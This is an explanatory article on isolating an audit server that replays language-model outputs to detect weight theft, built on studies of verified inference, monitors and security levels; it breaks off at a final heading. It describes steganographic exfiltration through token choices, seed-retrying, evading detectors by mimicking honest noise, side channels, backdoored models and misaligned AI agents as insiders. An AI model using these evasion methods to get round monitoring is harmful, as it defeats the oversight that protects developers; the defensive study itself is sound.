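# Isolating an audit server that replays AI model outputs: from access controls and containers to a full air gap

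## What an audit server does and why it needs isolation

An audit server is a trusted machine on which an AI company re-runs a sample of its language model's past replies to check that its inference servers, the machines that run the model for users, produced them properly. The audit server holds the same model as the inference servers and receives records of their inputs and outputs. If its result differs from the logged reply by more than ordinary computing error allows, something has changed on the inference side. The cause may be a bug, a wrong setting or an intruder.

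The design is meant to guard against an intruder, who would most want to steal the model's weights. These are the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run the model without the company. Weights are large files, so a company can slow a theft by capping how much data leaves the data centre each day. Anthropic announced limits of this kind in May 2025. A company can restrict developers' remote logins and system logs to very little data, but it can't restrict the model's replies as tightly, because sending replies is the service. The replies also add up to a lot of data. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, put ChatGPT's output in February 2024 at about 100 billion words a day. At six bytes a word, that is about 600 gigabytes.

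Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (November 2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, asked how much an attacker in full control of an inference server could smuggle out through the replies alone, and designed an audit server to reduce the amount. In their illustration, weights of 1,000 gigabytes pass through a channel of 800 gigabytes a day in 1.25 days. (They print the first figure as "1000Gb", which normally means gigabits, but the sum only works in gigabytes.)

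### Hiding a message in ordinary text

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the serving software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. The process then repeats with that token added to the text. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, each choice can carry at most log₂(200,000), or about 17.6 bits. An attacker could use all of that capacity by ignoring the model's scores and choosing tokens only to encode the weights file, but the replies would be gibberish and even a simple filter would stop them.

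Steganography, hiding a message inside innocent-looking content, is slower and much harder to detect. At many points in a reply, several tokens would work equally well. If "big" stands for 0 and "large" for 1, an accomplice posing as a customer can read one bit from that word, while anyone else sees a normal sentence. Filtering out unnatural-looking text does not solve this. Nicholas Hopper, John Langford and Luis von Ahn proved in 2002 that, if standard cryptography works at all, a sender can hide messages in text that a given efficient filter flags hardly more often than it flags honest text.

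A small experiment in *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper to that of Rinberg and colleagues, supports the same conclusion. The team tested a detector that measures only how probable the served tokens are on average. They ran a degraded copy of a model and adjusted its temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is, until the average matched that of the proper model, and the detector's performance fell to near chance.

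What the company has and an outside observer lacks is the seed. The "random" draw is really a calculation that starts from a number, the seed, and the same seed always gives the same draw. In the method that most serving software uses, the Gumbel-max trick, the seed fixes a random bonus for every token in the vocabulary, and the token with the highest total wins:

chosen token = the *i* that maximises (score*ᵢ* + *T* × bonus*ᵢ*)

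where *T* is the temperature. Once the seed is on record, the choice between "big" and "large" is no longer free. One of them was the right answer, and a trusted machine with the same model can work out which.

### The replay

The company's API server, through which all user traffic passes, logs every input and output together with the seed, the model version and the code version. The audit server, which Rinberg and colleagues call the verification server, then draws a random sample of these records and replays them with a trusted copy of the model and software. The security team investigates any discrepancies and, depending on what it finds, may throttle a user's traffic or take a suspect machine out of service for forensic work. This basic scheme only detects mismatches, usually after the reply has been sent. A stricter version holds replies back until they pass and regenerates any that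 fail.

The audit server replays a reply by feeding the model the prompt and the finished reply as a single input. In one pass, called prefill, the model processes all positions at once and computes scores for the next token at each position, based on the text that the user received. The server then adds the seeded bonuses and compares the highest-scoring token with the logged token at each position. If it generated the reply again instead, one innocent discrepancy would make the rest of the comparison useless, because a text that continues from "the cat sat beside" soon has nothing in common with one that continues from "the cat sat on". Generation is also slower because it has to finish each token before starting the next, which leaves much of the hardware idle. Karvonen and colleagues put the throughput of prefill at three to five times that of generation, so checking a reply takes much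 less hardware time than producing it.

### Honest noise

Two machines running the same model with the same input and seed sometimes produce different outputs, so a mismatch does not prove tampering. The differences come from rounding. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) gives the fullest account of them.

Computers store these values to a fixed number of significant digits. With three digits, adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 again changes nothing. Adding the two 4s together first gives 8, and adding that to 1,230 gives 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. The order of addition therefore changes the sum. Thinking Machines Lab shuffled a list of eight numbers 10,000 times, added them up each time, and got 102 different results.

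The article shows that a language model gives identical results every time it runs the same batch of requests on the same machine. The popular explanation for varying replies, that graphics processors (GPUs) finish their parallel work in an unpredictable order and so add things up differently on each run, is therefore mostly wrong for these models. Replies vary because a server processes many users' requests together, and the number in each batch depends on how busy it is. The software splits up its additions differently for different batch sizes, so a user's reply depends very slightly on how many other people are using the service at that moment. In one test, the lab sent the same prompt to a large Qwen model 1,000 times with the random draw switched off and collected 80 distinct replies, all identical for the first 102 tokens.

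An audit server does not recreate the original batch of requests, and it reads a whole reply in one pass, which also changes the shape of the computation. Some mismatches will therefore appear even when nobody has done anything wrong. The lab's remedy is to rewrite the software so that batch size no longer matters. Rinberg and colleagues put the extra inference overhead at about 60 per cent. The rewrite would remove the noise between identical machines, but the company would still need the log and a trusted machine to check it on.

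The amount of noise depends on the model and the serving software. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, replayed 250 honest replies from each of four open models. Between 0.40 and 1.75 per cent of tokens failed to match, but 41 to 87 per cent of replies, depending on the model, contained at least one mismatch. An operator who investigated every mismatch would therefore be investigating a large share of honest traffic.

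### Separating noise from tampering

Honest mismatches, however, are most common when the two leading tokens are nearly tied. If "large" has a total of 5.4 after the seeded bonuses and "big" has 5.3, a rounding difference of a little over 0.1 is enough to swap them. If "large" leads by 4, rounding will almost never change the order. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues found honest mismatch rates of roughly 10 to 40 per cent where the gap between the two tokens was narrowest, and below 0.1 per cent where it was widest.

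Rinberg and colleagues turn this into a number, the fixed-seed sampling likelihood: given the seed, how probable is it that honest noise alone would have produced the logged token? To estimate it they treat the noise in each score as following a bell curve of width σ. If the logged token trails the audit server's winner by a gap Δ, its likelihood score is

log Φ(−Δ / (σ√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the √2 is there because both scores are noisy. A token that matches has a gap of zero and scores log ½, about −0.69. The score falls as the gap widens. With σ set to 1, a threshold of −5 corresponds to a gap of about 3.5, and the audit server flags anything below it. Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for another. A strict one flags more honest tokens, and a lenient one leaves an attacker more tokens to choose from.

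The estimate wrongly rated about 0.1 per cent of correctly drawn tokens on Qwen3-30B-A3B as maximally suspicious. Rinberg and colleagues therefore added a second test, based on the token's rank in the model's raw scores before any seeded bonus. A token that passes the likelihood threshold is "safe". One that fails it but ranks in roughly the top eight is "suspicious", and one that fails both tests is "dangerous".

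### How much the check leaves an attacker

Rinberg and colleagues took 500 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and had four open models of 3 to 30 billion parameters (Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B) answer each in up to 500 tokens. They replayed these honest replies, without staging an attack, and counted how many different tokens would have passed at each position. A choice among n admissible tokens conveys at most log₂ n bits, so it conveys nothing when only one token passes and at most one bit when two pass. The sum of these limits over all positions is an upper bound on the information any encoding could carry through those replies.

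For Qwen3-30B-A3B, an attacker who wanted to stay undetected could use less than 0.5 per cent of the channel's full capacity, with fewer than 0.01 per cent of honest tokens wrongly flagged as dangerous. This slows the attacker down more than 200 times, so a theft that would have taken two days takes over a year. Prompts of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens weakened the result only slightly.

The ceiling assumes conditions that favour the attacker, who knows the seed and shares an exact copy of the model's probabilities with the accomplice outside. The bound is tighter if the accomplice does not know the seed. Only about 2 per cent of positions in the experiments allowed any real choice, usually between two tokens, which gives roughly 0.02 bits per token, compared with a full capacity of about 16. That figure requires further conditions on how the system generates its randomness, and the paper describes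 the underlying model as very simplified.

The numbers also don't account for attackers, who can choose prompts that produce more near-ties than ordinary conversation does. Nobody has measured how many more. The experiment covered only plain token-by-token generation, but many companies speed up their service with speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them. Replaying that process may require logging more about each token.

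### From flagged tokens to an alarm

A false-positive rate of 0.01 per cent applies to each token. The 250 honest replies that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues collected from Llama-3.2-3B contain about 52,000 tokens, so an operator should expect around five false flags in that batch. Rinberg and colleagues deliberately left open how to combine tokens into an alarm. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tried the simplest rule, which raises an alarm at the first dangerous token. It raised false alarms on at least 98 per cent of honest streams of 250 replies and missed one attack completely. In that attack, the intruder could not see the seed and produced many mismatches, but they were all high-ranking tokens and so counted as suspicious rather than dangerous. On Qwen3-30B-A3B the attack ran at 0.12 bits per token, about 0.75 per cent of a 16-bit channel, which is above the supposed ceiling. The ceiling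 holds only if someone also acts on a surge of suspicious tokens.

Their own method pools weak evidence across replies. The monitor starts with an evidence value of 1. It multiplies the value by a factor above 1 after each reply that contains a mismatch at too wide a gap, and by a factor of 1 or less after any other reply. The factors are set so that honest traffic does not raise the value on average. By a theorem Jean Ville published in 1939, the chance that the value ever reaches 200 on honest traffic is then at most 1 in 200, however long the monitor runs. With an allowance for calibration error, the total risk of a false alarm is 1 per cent. In the tests, this monitor caught the attack that the simple rule had missed. It did so in every stream, typically within 6 to 14 replies, and raised no false alarms. The guarantee assumes that the company calibrated the monitor on traffic it knew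 to be clean, with the same model, serving software and mix of prompts.

An attacker who knows the seed can imitate honest noise, and the monitor had mixed results against this attack. On Qwen3-32B, it caught every stream that leaked 0.026 bits per token, after a median of 85 replies. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a noisier model, it caught none at 0.030. At that rate, leaking 1,000 gigabytes of weights would take about 260 trillion tokens, or more than five years of ChatGPT's 2024 output, even if every reply leaked data. Leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take about 8,400 tokens, or roughly thirty replies. Replay therefore makes stealing a large model very slow but does little to protect a small secret.

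### Bugs and wrong settings

An audit server can help a company find faults in its own service, even if the company isn't worried about weight theft. Karvonen and colleagues point to a fault in Anthropic's service that went unnoticed for weeks in 2025. It kept the software from choosing the most likely tokens, and users who wrote in English sometimes got back Thai or Chinese characters, or code with obvious syntax errors. Replay is well suited to finding such a fault because the served tokens would repeatedly differ from the ones the seed prescribed.

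To test this, they ran three models on 2,000 prompts, changed one setting at a time on the inference side, and replayed the output on a correctly configured machine with the same type of GPU. The share of tokens that matched was as follows.

| Change on the inference side | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 97% | 98% | 99% |
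| Model's working memory stored at 8 bits | 97% | 97% | 96% |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 92% | 92% | 93% |
| Wrong seed | 76% | 79% | 85% |

Even with the wrong seed, at least three-quarters of tokens match, because at most positions the model gives one token nearly all the probability and the random bonus doesn't change which token is chosen. Raw match counts are therefore insensitive, so the detector averages the size of the gaps over many tokens. It detected 4-bit compression almost perfectly within 300 tokens, while detecting 8-bit working memory typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the standard detector missed the smallest change, a temperature off by 0.1, when the range of accepted behaviour had to cover several kinds of hardware.

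### Why the audit server needs protecting

All of these results assume that the audit server has not been compromised. Rinberg and colleagues list this among five assumptions about trust and call it one of the core challenges of the proposal, because an attacker skilled enough to take over the inference servers may well try the same methods on the audit server. An attacker who succeeds can make every record come back as a match. The audit server must also hold a full copy of the weights to replay anything, so installing one creates another place to steal them from.

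An audit server is easier to isolate than an inference server. No user waits for it, so it can run slowly and at intervals on simple code. It needs to see only a small random sample of the traffic, and it can send back as little as one bit per record, indicating a match or mismatch. Rinberg and colleagues let the operator decide how far to isolate it: "The degree of isolation of the Verification Server is a tunable security parameter." They give a range from access controls with containers to a full air gap, but do not work out the levels in between.

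In the weakest arrangement, the audit server is a program on shared infrastructure, and only accounts and permissions keep other people out. A container separates its processes from others on the machine, but they all still share the operating system's core, the kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel and relies on a small supervising program, the hypervisor, to keep it separate from other virtual machines. The operator can also give the audit server its own hardware, with administrators and software that the inference side does not share. Several of these arrangements can include a trusted execution environment, a region of the processor whose memory is closed even to the machine's own administrators. The strictest arrangements restrict the network itself. A data diode physically lets data travel in only one direction, while an air-gapped server has no network connection, so people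 must carry records to it on storage media. Each step removes something the attacker and the audit server shared, and most make it slower or more expensive to get records in and verdicts out.

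## Listing the attacks the isolation must stop

Before choosing between a container and an air gap, an operator should list who might attack the audit server, what they would want from it and what they can already do. Without that list, the operator will struggle to tell whether a barrier is too weak or a waste of money.

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) gives a usable format, stating the attacker's objective and means and then the defender's. The attacker wants the complete weights of a deployed model, already controls the server that holds them, and has fake customer accounts to receive the data. The attacker has no physical access, so they cannot copy the weights to a USB drive. The defender inspects outgoing traffic and has a fixed chance *p* of noticing the intrusion each day, so a theft that takes *T* days succeeds with probability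 (1 − *p*)^*T*.

The assumed size of the stolen weights can greatly change the estimated risk of theft. Brown and colleagues found that a thief can compress weights much further than a company can for everyday use, because the thief can repair the model afterwards with extra training. They compressed a model of 1.5 billion parameters 16-fold, and after retraining its accuracy on a standard knowledge test was only 1.6 per cent lower. Suppose replay stretches a two-day theft to 400 days, and the company has a 1 per cent chance of noticing it each day. The theft would then succeed less than 2 per cent of the time. If the attacker first compressed the weights 16-fold, it would take 25 days and succeed 78 per cent of the time. The test model was far smaller than a commercial one, but a threat list should still use the compressed size of the weights.

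### False approval and weight theft

An attacker could make the audit server approve everything or steal its copy of the weights, and the two dangers call for different defences.

An attacker could make the audit server falsely approve outputs without changing its program, just by lowering the threshold that separates honest noise from tampering, which may be a single number in a settings file. The server would still send out the usual number of verdicts, so a cap on outgoing data would not help. Protection depends on controlling what gets in, such as logins, software updates, administrators' commands and the records themselves. Records are especially risky because attackers can write them, with an accomplice posing as a customer to compose the prompt and the compromised inference server composing the reply. A carefully built record could exploit a flaw in the software that reads it. Isolation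 can't close this path completely, because the audit server needs records to check.

To steal a model's weights, an attacker has to get a very large file out, so limits on outgoing data work well. Even so, the extra copy of the weights on the audit server is a risk. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, describes 38 ways of stealing weights, including finding an additional, less secure copy. It advises companies to keep all copies on a limited number of closely monitored systems. A company that guards its inference servers well but its audit server badly may be worse off than with no audit server, because a thief can take the weights from the audit server without having to hide anything in a reply.

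### The five trust assumptions

Rinberg and colleagues list five assumptions that their scheme needs. Isolation bears directly on the two that concern the audit server. The other three concern the log, the choice of records and the seeds, which mostly depend on other machines.

The audit server must run its code correctly. Isolation helps a great deal because an intruder on the inference side then needs a separate way into the audit server. Rinberg and colleagues also suggest keeping the code simple, watching every change to it, and running several audit servers under independent teams so that an attacker would have to take over all of them. But isolation doesn't help if an intruder altered the serving software before the company copied it to the audit server, because both machines will then change the replies in the same way and the replies will match. Rinberg and colleagues propose using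 a version of the code from before the intrusion, which only works if the company knows when the intrusion began. An earlier intrusion can also corrupt the alarm settings. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues assume that the attacker can't alter the calibration data, but if a company calibrates its monitor during an intrusion, the monitor will treat the intruder's traffic as normal.

The audit server must also not become a route for weight theft. Of the assumptions about the server, this is the one isolation comes closest to securing. The operator can block all outgoing traffic except the verdicts, so a thief on the server could send out almost no data. The main gap is physical access. Rinberg and colleagues exclude attackers with unrestricted physical access to the hardware, and Brown and colleagues exclude physical insiders. With an air gap, people carry data in and out of the room on storage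 media instead of sending it over a cable, so the operator has to add those people to the threat list.

Isolating the audit server does not ensure that the records are complete and truthful. A compromised system could send a customer a reply without logging it, or log the reply the model should have given while sending a different one. In the second case, the audit server would correctly report a match. An attacker might also delete or edit records later. Cryptographic ledgers can expose later changes to a record, but they can't correct one that was false when it was written. The logging therefore has to happen on a machine that an intruder on the inference server does not control.

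An attacker must not be able to predict or influence which records the audit server will check. An attacker who can predict the sample can produce those replies honestly and hide data in the rest. Isolation helps if the audit server receives every record and picks the sample at random itself, because the selection then stays inside the isolated server. If an outside machine picks the sample and forwards only those records, an attacker on that machine can see or influence the selection, even if the audit server is air-gapped.

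Finally, the randomness used in inference must be trustworthy, and isolating the audit server does not ensure that. Suppose an intruder can retry seeds, and "big" and "large" are equally likely at some point in a reply. To send one bit, the intruder assigns a bit value to each word and runs the model normally with different seeds until the word for that bit appears, which takes about two tries. Encoding ten bits in a reply takes about 1,000 tries. At ten bits per reply, a 256-bit key fits into 26 replies, and each replays perfectly because it is the genuine output for its logged seed.

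Rinberg and colleagues let outside attackers set the seeds in their main threat model but forbid it in their appendix on trust, which also requires a limit on retries. An operator should follow the appendix. Hiding the seeds from the inference server would be safer still, since the monitor described earlier needed only a few replies to catch an attacker who could not see them. Hiding them requires extra architecture, such as an isolated component that draws the tokens, and Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues do not assume that the seeds stay secret once an intruder controls the whole server.

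### The attackers, in rising order

RAND sorts attackers by resources and skill, and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers each should stop. The last column of the table below applies the levels to an audit server.

| Level | What the system can probably stop | Attacker of an audit server |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Outside opportunist with ready-made tools |
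| SL2 | Most professional attacks of moderate effort | Skilled outside opportunist |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ordinary employee, or administrator with root access |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | State service on a routine operation, perhaps through a supplier |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | State service that has made these weights a priority |

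An outside opportunist gets in through unpatched software or a stolen password and may not know that the audit server exists. Installing updates promptly and requiring strong logins stop most such attacks. These measures do much less against an ordinary employee, who has a valid account and knows where things are. RAND does not include insiders among the threats SL2 is meant to stop, and calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

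An administrator with root access has unrestricted control of a machine's operating system and can usually read its memory, replace its programs and edit its files. Permissions and containers on that machine don't prevent this. If the same administrators manage the inference servers and the audit server, an attacker who takes over one of their accounts controls both. An administrator may also be software. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, counts autonomous AI agents as insiders alongside employees and contractors. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) makes a similar case and notes that official definitions of insider risk cover unintended harm as well as malice. The list should therefore include an AI agent with administrator rights on both the inference servers and the audit server, even if no one suspects it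 of malice.

A compromised supplier can reach a machine that no outsider can log into, because the operator willingly installs the supplier's product. In December 2022, attackers planted a malicious component among the packages that PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, depends on. Hardware is a risk too. Guo and Tomlinson describe the management controller, a small computer on a server's motherboard that lets administrators restart and repair the machine remotely. This controller works independently of the operating system and connects to a separate management network, so the audit server is not isolated if the operator unplugs its main network cable but leaves the controller connected. RAND treats suppliers as a route of attack rather than a class of attacker, so the level of defence needed depends on who is attacking through the supplier.

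A state intelligence service can use all of these routes. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) reports that states are trying to reach American AI technology by recruiting insiders and by getting people hired for remote jobs under false pretences, so an ordinary employee may also be a state's agent. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, for which the think tank IAPS drew on 21 experts, reports that Chinese state-sponsored hackers have stayed undetected in critical American networks for months or years. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that leading AI developers have acknowledged they can't yet defend against insiders working with a foreign intelligence service.

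Rinberg and colleagues want their scheme to help a company move from SL3 to SL4, and to provide a basis for SL5, by making covert theft of the weights take days or years instead of minutes or hours. An audit server protected only to SL3 would undo much of that gain, because an attacker who can beat SL3 defences would target the weakest machine that holds the weights. RAND's example of an SL4 system has isolated storage for the weights, hardware-enforced limits on output, and four independent layers of security, compared with two for SL3 and eight for SL5. RAND also warns that extra spending against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap in another, so a data diode, for instance, would not stop a bribed administrator in the server room.

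The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues have since published a first version of a standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026). In an undated talk, *Security*, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most leading laboratories were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. If that is still roughly right, many companies would need better protection against their own insiders before an audit server could bring them up to SL4.

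### What replay cannot see

Even if all five assumptions hold, replay only tests whether the tokens in a reply are the ones the model should have produced. An intruder can leave every token unchanged and send data by varying the pauses between them, with a short pause for 0 and a longer one for 1. This is a side channel, a path that carries information through a by-product of computation, such as timing, power use or radio emissions. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the attacker has no side channels. They recommend sending replies at a steady pace and padding them to standard lengths, which are changes to the inference service, not the audit server. IAPS thinks today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against attackers who measure its power use or emissions.

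A thief can also take the weights from somewhere else. A developer with valid credentials might copy them to outside storage, or a badly configured training job might write them to a folder that anyone can read. Backups are a harder case because companies usually encrypt them with a key, and replay is weak at stopping secrets that small from leaking. An attacker who copies an encrypted backup from a poorly guarded storage service then needs only the key. If the compromised inference server can access the key, the figures in the previous section suggest that the attacker can hide it in a few dozen replies.

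In other attacks, the replies are genuine model outputs. Rinberg and colleagues say their scheme offers no defence against a model that reveals its own weights as intended behaviour. If someone had trained a model to do this in response to a secret phrase, the audit server's copy would do the same and the replay would match. In distillation, customers collect large numbers of ordinary replies and train a cheaper model to imitate them. They do not need to break into anything, and the replies match when replayed.

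Stricter isolation of the audit server would not stop any of these attacks, so the operator should budget separately for defenses against them. The table lists them alongside the attacks that isolation can affect.

| Attack | Assumption broken | Kind of barrier needed |
|---|---|---|
| Logging in to the audit server with a stolen password | Correct execution | Separate accounts and strict access controls |
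| Sending a record that exploits a flaw in the replay software | Correct execution | Simple record-reading code inside a container or virtual machine |
| Breaking out of a container or virtual machine on a shared computer | Correct execution; no theft route | Separate hardware |
| Abusing root access to change the code, threshold or verdicts | Correct execution | Separate staff, approval by two people, attestation |
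| Tampering with hardware, firmware or software before delivery | Correct execution; no theft route | Independent suppliers, signed software, attestation |
| Sending the audit server's weights out over a network | No theft route | Egress limit, data diode or air gap |
| Carrying the weights out on a disk | No theft route | Guarded room and control of storage media |
| Leaving replies out of the log or falsifying them | Complete and truthful records | Trusted logging outside the inference server |
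| Predicting or steering the sample | Unpredictable sample | Random choice on a trusted machine |
| Choosing or retrying seeds | Trusted randomness | Seeds from a trusted machine, with a limit on retries |
| Signalling through the timing of replies | None; the scheme excludes side channels | Steady pace and padded replies |
| Stealing backups or developers' copies | None; outside the scheme | Encryption, guarded keys and limited access |
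| Distilling the model, or training it to reveal its weights | None; the replies are genuine | Limits on customers' queries; checks on the model before release |

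## Getting records in and verdicts out

However strictly an operator isolates an audit server, some data has to cross the barrier. Records, new model releases and seeds go in, and verdicts come out. The operator should check incoming data very carefully and keep the output very small.

### A log that nobody can quietly rewrite

Rinberg and colleagues propose keeping the stored records in a Merkle tree, a structure made of hashes, so that any later change to them can be detected. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, commonly 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same fingerprint.

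With four records, the logging device first hashes each one to get h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄. It then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes again, until one is left:

h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂)

h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)

root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

Changing one character of record 3 changes h₃, which changes h₃₄ and then the root. The device signs the root with a private key that no other machine holds. To check record 3 against the signed root, the audit server needs only the record, h₄ and h₁₂, from which it can recalculate the root. In a log of a million records, it needs 20 hashes (640 bytes) in addition to the record. When a fifth record arrives, the device hashes the old root together with h₅ to make a new root. Anyone who kept the old root can confirm that no earlier records were changed or removed.

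An intruder who takes over the logging device could still build and sign a different tree. Rinberg and colleagues therefore suggest that every system that uses a ledger entry keep its own copy of the hash and periodically check that the entry still exists. The intruder would then have to alter all of those copies too.

Logging is safest on the last trusted machine that a reply passes through on its way out, because no ledger can correct a record that was false from the start. That machine should block anything it hasn't logged. Rinberg and colleagues add a "one-in-one-out" rule, under which every outgoing message must answer an incoming request, so an intruder can't send data out unless someone outside has sent a request.

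### Fixing the records before drawing the sample

The logging device should close a batch of records, sign the root and send it to the audit server before the server draws its sample. If the server asked for record 3 before receiving the signed root, an intruder in the storage system could run the model honestly on that prompt and hand over the clean result. If the root arrived first, the substitute wouldn't match the root. The server should also count a missing record as a mismatch, since an intruder could otherwise claim to have lost the incriminating ones.

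A compromised audit server could also leak data through its requests for particular records. Choosing one record from a billion takes about 30 bits, so each request could carry about 30 times as much as a one-bit verdict. The operator can avoid this by sending in every record and having the server choose internally. At ChatGPT's 2024 volume, the replies alone would come to about 600 gigabytes a day, but a large inward flow doesn't help anyone steal weights. This arrangement also works over a one-way link.

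*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that already works in roughly this order. A customer signs a request that fixes the model, the software, the type of GPU, the driver version, the sampling rules and the seed. If the prompt relies on outside documents, the request can include the root of a Merkle tree of those documents, so that a replay uses the same ones. The company running the model encrypts the request and reply and publishes them with a signed receipt containing a hash of each. For a limited time, anyone can demand a replay. A committee of verifiers then repeats the computation inside trusted execution environments, and each verifier reports only a match or a mismatch. Several servers hold shares of the decryption key and release them only to a machine that has proved which code it is running.

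An audit server could reuse EigenAI's list of settings and its method of releasing keys, but two other features of EigenAI would be dangerous here. The company that runs the model signs its own receipts. An audit server has to assume that an intruder controls the inference side, so a separate device must sign them. EigenAI also lets the customer choose the seed, and in a weight theft the customer may be the thief's accomplice.

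### Records as hostile input

Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all outside data in a staging area until it passes automated screening and human review. They concede that no known screening reliably stops a skilled attacker, and people could not review hundreds of millions of records a day.

An audit server can strictly limit what it accepts. A text record can be a list of token numbers followed by the seed, settings and version numbers, each in a fixed position. The program that reads it checks that the list is not too long, that every token number is in the vocabulary and that the versions are approved. It rejects any record that fails these checks. It never has to open a document, unpack a compressed file or run code that came with the record. It should report rejected records as mismatches, because otherwise an intruder could exempt any reply from checking by damaging its record.

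Text written to manipulate a language model does little harm during a replay, because the server only computes scores for tokens that already exist and takes no action based on them. The text becomes dangerous again if the company has an AI agent read and investigate the flagged conversations. That agent should run outside the audit server and be unable to change the server's settings.

### Model releases

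New models arrive rarely, but each delivery is very large and contains software that the audit server will run. Rinberg and colleagues suggest a second ledger for model versions. The audit server hashes the files it receives and compares the result with the ledger entry. A match shows that the files are the registered release, but not that the release was clean when somebody registered it. Thiergart and colleagues require testing and a signature before any code runs on a machine with access to the weights, and the same rule suits an audit server. The release should also reach the audit server before customers start using it, or records will pile up that the server cannot replay.

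Even small differences in software can spoil the comparison. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of Ollama, a program for running language models, which skips the random draw when its filters leave only one possible token. If the audit server's software makes the draw anyway, the two machines will use different random numbers from then on, and honest replies will look tampered with. Calculating each random number from the seed and the token's position in the reply avoids this, because a skipped draw then has no effect on later ones.

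### Seeds and the key that expands them

Generating a reply takes many random numbers, which the software calculates from one short seed σ. Rinberg and colleagues recommend mixing in a secret key K, so the calculation becomes H(K, σ). Without the key, an attacker who knows the seed can't work out the numbers in advance or search for seeds that happen to spell out a message.

The audit server needs the same key to replay anything. The key is only a few hundred bits long and seldom changes, so two staff members could carry it in and load it by hand. Each record then needs to include only the short seed and a note of which key was used.

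A stricter version also mixes in the text so far. The randomness for the next token becomes H(K, σ, x), where x is the prompt plus every token already chosen, so nobody can know the draw for token 50 before choosing tokens 1 to 49. If the inference server does this calculation itself, an intruder can still try different continuations before sending one. Rinberg and colleagues would limit this search by requiring the server to send tokens at a minimum speed. Their estimate of roughly 0.02 bits per token depends partly on this requirement and partly on the seed being longer than the reply, which means about 8,800 bits for 500 tokens and a vocabulary of 200,000. A trusted API server can stretch a short seed to that length.

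Theorem 5.2, presented as the paper's tightest bound, requires that the inference server not hold the key. The server sends each token it has chosen to a trusted component, which returns the randomness for the next one. The intruder can't explore alternatives, because every request commits the server to a token.

That component has to respond for every token the service produces, which at ChatGPT's 2024 volume would be about 1.5 million times a second. It also has to stay online, because the service stops if it goes down. Rinberg and colleagues argue that the cryptography takes little compute compared with running the model, but they leave open how to combine such a component with an isolated audit server. The audit server is trusted and already has the key, but using it for this job would require a permanent two-way connection to the inference servers, which are the machines the operator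 wants to isolate the audit server from.

A separate machine could supply the randomness while the audit server stays isolated with its own copy of the key. The separate machine would hold no weights and could run a very small program. But it would be exposed to the inference side, and an intruder who stole its key could again calculate draws in advance. The minimum-speed rule is probably better for most operators, since it needs no such machine, though it gives up some protection.

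### How many records to replay

Suppose attackers have tampered with a fraction *p* of all messages and the audit server picks messages at random. Each pick misses the tampering with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* picks all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 99 per cent chance of catching at least one tampered message, that probability must be no more than 0.01:

*n* ≥ ln 0.01 / ln(1 − *p*)

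With *p* at 1 per cent, this gives 459 picks, which Rinberg and colleagues round to 460. A single example may not be enough to tell tampering from honest noise, so an operator may want more. The chance of catching at least *k* tampered messages comes from the binomial distribution:

P(at least *k*) = 1 − Σ C(*n*, *j*) *p*^*j* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*), summed over *j* from 0 to *k* − 1

For *k* = 100 and the same 99 per cent confidence, Rinberg and colleagues get 12,460 picks. On average 10,000 would be enough, and the other 2,460 allow for an unlucky sample.

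Neither formula includes the amount of traffic, so a service with ten times the traffic would need the same number of checks. One terabyte (TB, or 1,000 gigabytes) of text a day, in messages of 2 kilobytes, is 500 million messages, and checking 12,460 of them covers 0.0025 per cent.

The number of picks needed rises as tampering gets rarer, roughly as 4.6/*p*, where *p* is the fraction of messages tampered with. Catching an attacker who uses one message in 10,000 takes about 46,000 picks. But that attacker also steals data much more slowly. If the service sends 1 TB a day, one message in 10,000 amounts to 100 megabytes a day, so stealing 1 TB of weights would take more than 27 years even if those messages contained nothing but stolen data. If the attacker compressed the weights 16-fold, it would still take 20 months.

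These figures give the chance of picking a tampered message, but the replay must still detect the tampering. The monitor that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues built sometimes needed dozens of replies even when every one was leaking, and mixing in 99 honest replies for each bad one would greatly weaken the evidence. The operator also needs a full sample from each group it wants to judge. A sample of 460 from the whole service may include nothing from a particular server, and reaching the same confidence about each of 1,000 servers would take 460,000 picks.

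### How much the verdicts could leak

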